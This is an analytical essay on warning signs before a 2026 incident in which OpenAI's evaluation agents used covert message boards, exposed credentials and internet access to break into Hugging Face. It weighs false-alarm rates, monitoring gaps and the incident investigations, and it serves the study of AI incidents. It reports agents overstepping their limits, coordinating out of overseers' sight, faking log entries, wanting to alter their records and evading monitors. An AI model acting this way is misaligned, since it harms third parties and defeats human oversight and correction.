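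OpenAI's report does not say what the team that saw the messages and internet access in late May concluded, or whom it told. Responders traced the alert of 27 June to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI doesn't give their reasons, but agents in a hacking test would be expected to scan networks, so the alert may have looked routine in Vaughan's sense.

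Late on 4 July, heavy use by agents made Artifactory unavailable. The next day, responders took it offline and withdrew the agents' credentials. They then blocked the route to administrator control and brought a rebuilt version online early on 6 July. Rebuilding the service erased the message board, but only as a side effect, because those leading the response did not know the board existed or why it mattered. On-call staff had connected the activity to a message board only eight days earlier.

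Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. As with the 737 MAX, operation continued after only a partial fix. Agents were back on the internet about 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online, and had a new message board later that day.

The leaders might have stopped the evaluations for longer if they had known about the board. The usual security response to an intruder who takes control of a server is to close the route and change the passwords, but agents that cooperate when they should be working separately may look for another route. In its running account, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI acknowledges that it first understood the break-in primarily as a security issue. As with Dunn's memo before Three Mile Island, the information existed but had not reached the people deciding what to do.

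### Earlier misuse of Hugging Face accounts

The closest precursors were two events in May, and OpenAI has not said that anyone noticed either at the time. On 13 May, an agent used somebody else's exposed Hugging Face credential to look for a file. On 26 May, agents in a separate research project found six such credentials and used them to create a repository on the site. OpenAI says it has no evidence that the second event was connected to the July attack.

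These events resemble the later attack more closely than the four signs in the table do, because they involved the same company and the same kind of exposed credential. If the definition of a break-in includes using a stranger's account, the failure had already happened in May, and the signs of late June and July came too late to warn of it.

### What there was time to do

The research model behind most of the July attack was in training during May and June, while agents had access to the message board and the internet. OpenAI later found that this training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing their surroundings and finding unofficial ways to communicate. Someone who acted on the May observation could therefore have changed both the model's training and where it ran.

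OpenAI was already evaluating the model by 27 June. Stopping that day's run would probably not have prevented the break-in, which came from runs launched on or after 7 July. A useful response also needed to change the conditions of later runs, for example by cutting off Artifactory or having someone monitor the agents. Six days, or even the two days between the outage and the restart, gave OpenAI enough time to keep the evaluations off until it had made such changes.

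OpenAI had a monitoring tool that might have helped, but it didn't use it on the agents in these evaluations. The tool used other models to monitor the written reasoning of many models in training and of most of OpenAI's internal coding agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) claims that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because OpenAI used hindsight to make the monitors in its investigation better at finding this kind of behaviour, and it doesn't say whether the version now in use benefited from that. It also gives no false-positive rate.

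Two OpenAI employees had apparently identified this gap months earlier. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces a September *New York Times* report about their emails to top executives, in which they wrote that OpenAI was not appropriately monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible to release the models on time, and the employees say no extra security followed.

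Like Robbie Miller's email at Uber, these messages reached people with the authority to act and concerned a weakness that later contributed to the failure. They are stronger evidence than a general complaint about culture, because OpenAI later confirmed that its monitors did not cover these evaluations. But nobody has collected similar emails from other AI companies, or counted the concerns at OpenAI that were not followed by a failure.

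### The missing number of false alarms

The internal warning signs are hard to test mainly because OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts led to no serious harm. Ignoring the 27 June alert looks reckless if it was one of three that year, but if hacking evaluations set off the same tool every day, the staff who let the run continue may have been following a rule that had worked hundreds of times.

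The nearest available figure comes from a lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026. State officials had previously said that California's incident law did not require the break-in to be reported. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the state alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported only 27 of these incidents. Sài Gòn Giải Phóng's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, relaying NBC News, gives the same numbers. The allegations are unproven, and the incidents were not necessarily all successful attacks.

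If the Hugging Face break-in was the only serious one among 80 incidents, about 1.25% of them became serious. The true figure could be higher, because the complaint also mentions incidents involving the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites, which some people would call serious. At least one of the incidents in the complaint happened after July. The percentage of alerts that turn out to be serious could be much lower than 1.25%, because the 80 are cases that OpenAI recognised as a loss of control, and staff may have dismissed many other alerts.

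This rough figure is enough to compare precautions. Suppose a break-in like this one costs everybody involved $50 million, and stopping an evaluation for a week costs $500,000 and prevents half of such break-ins. Stopping is then worthwhile only if the chance of a break-in is above 2%, so an alert with a 1.25% chance of leading to one would not justify it. Having a researcher spend a day reading the agents' messages might cost $2,000. If that prevented only a tenth of break-ins, it would be worthwhile above 0.04%, so the same alert would justify it.

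The first message board also serves as a rough control, because agents used it for almost eight weeks, from 12 May until the outage of 4 July, without attacking Hugging Face's servers. Someone who knew this on 5 July could have found it reassuring, although agents on the board had shared what they learned about getting onto the internet.

METR's data on individual agents could make the evidence that message boards lead to attacks look stronger than it is. Of 533 agents that had been on the new board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. As evidence, these agents are much closer to one case than to 533, because about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the same research model and they were all reading the same messages.

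One sign does have proper controls, because OpenAI knows the full list of tasks. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one ((0.93/198) / (0.07/700)). Many of these unsolved tasks were probably impossible. According to METR, the creators of ExploitGym had estimated that 30% to 40% of the target programs could not be exploited in the intended way, and their paper was public by 8 July, since agents had read it by then.

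OpenAI could probably have identified most of the unsolved tasks beforehand from earlier models' results. Removing them, or telling agents that they could report a task as impossible, would have been an easy precaution. But the ratio of 47 shows only which tasks drew agents to the board. An investigator would have to compare whole evaluations, including those with many impossible tasks and no break-in, to learn whether impossible tasks also predict break-ins.

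### "Could have" and "should have"

On 26 August, OpenAI published its technical report and a shorter summary. It wrote in the report that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but wrote in the summary that they "should have".

The first version means only that staff had the information and some way of acting on it, which the dates support. The second implies that the signals were strong enough to justify acting. Whether they were depends on how often similar signals were harmless, which can't be determined from hindsight. OpenAI may have meant only that staff should respond to such signals from now on, which is a reasonable lesson to draw from a failure.

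Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* both quote the milder version, but The Next Web's headline makes a stronger claim than either of OpenAI's sentences. An earlier response might have prevented the break-in, or it might have been another partial fix like the one on 5 July.

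METR can't settle who was at fault, because it barely examined the period before July. OpenAI set the scope of METR's review as 26 June to 13 July, and METR saw only one transcript from before the rebuild of 6 July. In that transcript, an agent discovers a message board. The May events, the safeguards and OpenAI's handling of the incident were outside the scope. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May, but METR doesn't say when the researchers learned this. The account of who knew what in May and June comes from OpenAI itself, apart from the work of advisers it hired.

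The July records also have weaknesses. METR found that agents had faked some entries in about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as small tests. It also had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. METR noticed no deliberate deception by the model but could not rule it out, and it found that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agents in the transcripts.

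OpenAI now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This reverses the burden of proof that Robert Lund described before the Challenger launch. Whether the rule is practical depends, again, on the number of false alarms.

According to the California complaint, an agent escaped its sandbox during training on 20 September and used an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run allegedly continued for another two hours until human reviewers stopped it. If that is accurate, the main problem was no longer detection but the delay in stopping the run.

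### What outsiders could have known

The best public list of similar behaviour before the break-in was METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. In mid-June 2026 it contained 44 incidents in which agents had clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR scored each for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and for deception. Twenty-five involved both.

A reader of this list could have expected agents to break rules to finish a task, and sometimes to hide it. METR noted that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 cases if the companies had applied it. This was relevant to OpenAI, whose monitors didn't cover the July evaluations. But no agent on the list had taken effective steps to disable a monitor or erase evidence from its logs, while in July at least 20% of the agents METR studied expressed interest in altering their own records.

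The list was a poor guide to which company would have the next serious incident. METR took 24 of its 44 cases from public documents. Of these, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks, and three came from OpenAI. Anthropic may have had more cases because it published more about its agents, rather than because they were more dangerous. Similarly, Columbia's foam losses were easier to count because more cameras had filmed them.

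The list also cannot be used to calculate a false-positive rate. METR selected the most interesting cases from its own tests and left out many others. It found more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating, but it does not report the number of tasks in which agents behaved properly.

A more formal attempt at warning came from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. In February 2026, Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* named seven indicators to watch:

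- scheming
- manipulation
- deception
- self-preserving behaviour
- unauthorised resource acquisition
- goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation
- gradual drift in a model's behaviour

The Institute for Security and Technology chose these categories before July, so it could not have fitted them to the break-in. The agents' actions at Hugging Face matched at least two of them. In August, the Institute's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) classified those actions as unauthorised resource acquisition and goal misgeneralisation.

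The Institute had already found evidence of all seven indicators in February, in experiments, academic research and products in use. Like the earlier chatbot deaths, this evidence was a reason for every developer to strengthen its controls, but it couldn't show when or where a failure would happen.

The Institute also defined warning levels, from 0 for normal operation to 5 for a fundamental breakdown of control. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator. The Institute assigned Level 2 in August, after the Hugging Face break-in and two other sets of incidents, but the February evidence already seems to have met that definition. If so, the most serious known case did not raise the warning level, and the scale would be of little use as an alarm.

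The levels also leave a lot to judgement. One condition for Level 4 is that three or more indicators appear in a single case. The Institute found exactly three in a case reported by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which an agent invented online identities to pressure a programmer into accepting malicious code. The case may have stayed at Level 2 because Level 4 also requires widespread incidents and measurable harm, but the published definitions don't make clear whether a case must meet every condition.

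Other warnings were broader still. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wrote after the break-in that it was an open secret that AI developers had long expected something like it (Toner, 2026). Fortune (2026) reports that researchers had warned of such incidents for years and that people had often dismissed them as alarmist. The essay *What Makes a Warning Shot?* refers to "countless" moments over the previous nine months that should have shown a break-in was possible. They may well have shown that, but if there were countless warnings and one break-in, each warning was very little help in predicting what would happen next.

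### What still surprised an expert

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, has described five things she got wrong when she began work on the case in late July. She knew that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, but expected to find a few that had escaped separately. She thought reports of agents leaving notes for one another were garbled. She assumed the agents had wanted the answers to their tasks, and she did not expect them to risk failing their own tasks to help others. The effort they put into altering their records also surprised her.

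This is good evidence that the public record did not make the form of the attack foreseeable. Cotra works on this kind of risk and knew the outcome, but she still failed to guess how it had happened, even though hindsight bias normally makes events seem more predictable. However, her account is one person's recollection, and someone who finds an incident alarming has a reason to stress how surprising it was.

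It is weaker evidence of what OpenAI could have foreseen. An OpenAI team had seen the message board in late May, before it surprised Cotra in late July. The numbers would probably have surprised that team too, but the idea that separate agents might cooperate should not have.

According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*, California's attorney general argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI chose to run models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed test environment without enough supervision. This argument does not depend on anyone having foreseen 1,200 cooperating agents. The alert of 27 June and the outage of 4 July are much stronger evidence for it than the general warnings, because they showed that this particular environment was not containing these agents.

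### Searching old logs

The break-in led other developers to look for similar events in their own records. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents, involving six runs, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were told they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open. The earliest incident was in April.

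The Hugging Face break-in was not the first of its kind by event date. Sorting the cases by that date would show a warning in April, three months before July, but Anthropic did not disclose the April incident until 30 July. An investigator looking in mid-July for a company to compare with OpenAI might well have misclassified Anthropic as a control.

Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. This is one of the few published rates in the field based on known numbers of both failures and runs, but it probably understates the danger because only runs with a working internet connection could fail this way. If only 1,000 runs had one, the rate among them was 0.6%. Anthropic may also have missed some incidents, since agents that reach the internet don't always leave an obvious trace.

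Other disclosures are harder to turn into rates. Axios reports that in the following weeks Meta, like Anthropic, said its models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing. The UK's AI Security Institute reported 17 unsanctioned actions in its own tests, 15 by a Claude Mythos 5 agent and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Those counts would show that Claude was more dangerous only if the two models had similar tasks and similar amounts of time. OpenAI says it searched millions of its models' runs for signs of misconduct. It found that complex forms of cheating had become more frequent during one of the training runs behind the model that led the attack, but its published charts don't show how many other training runs had the same increase without a break-in.

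Anthropic's search could support a proper retrospective test, because it produced a large set of runs in which nobody found a break-in. Investigators could take the six affected runs and several hundred others that also had an open connection, cut each transcript off before any break-in, and ask raters who don't know the outcomes to look for a sign chosen beforehand, such as an agent trying a credential that nobody had given it. This would measure the false-positive rate fairly precisely, but not the sensitivity, because the six runs come from only three incidents. Even if the sign had preceded all three, its true sensitivity could be as low as 37%.
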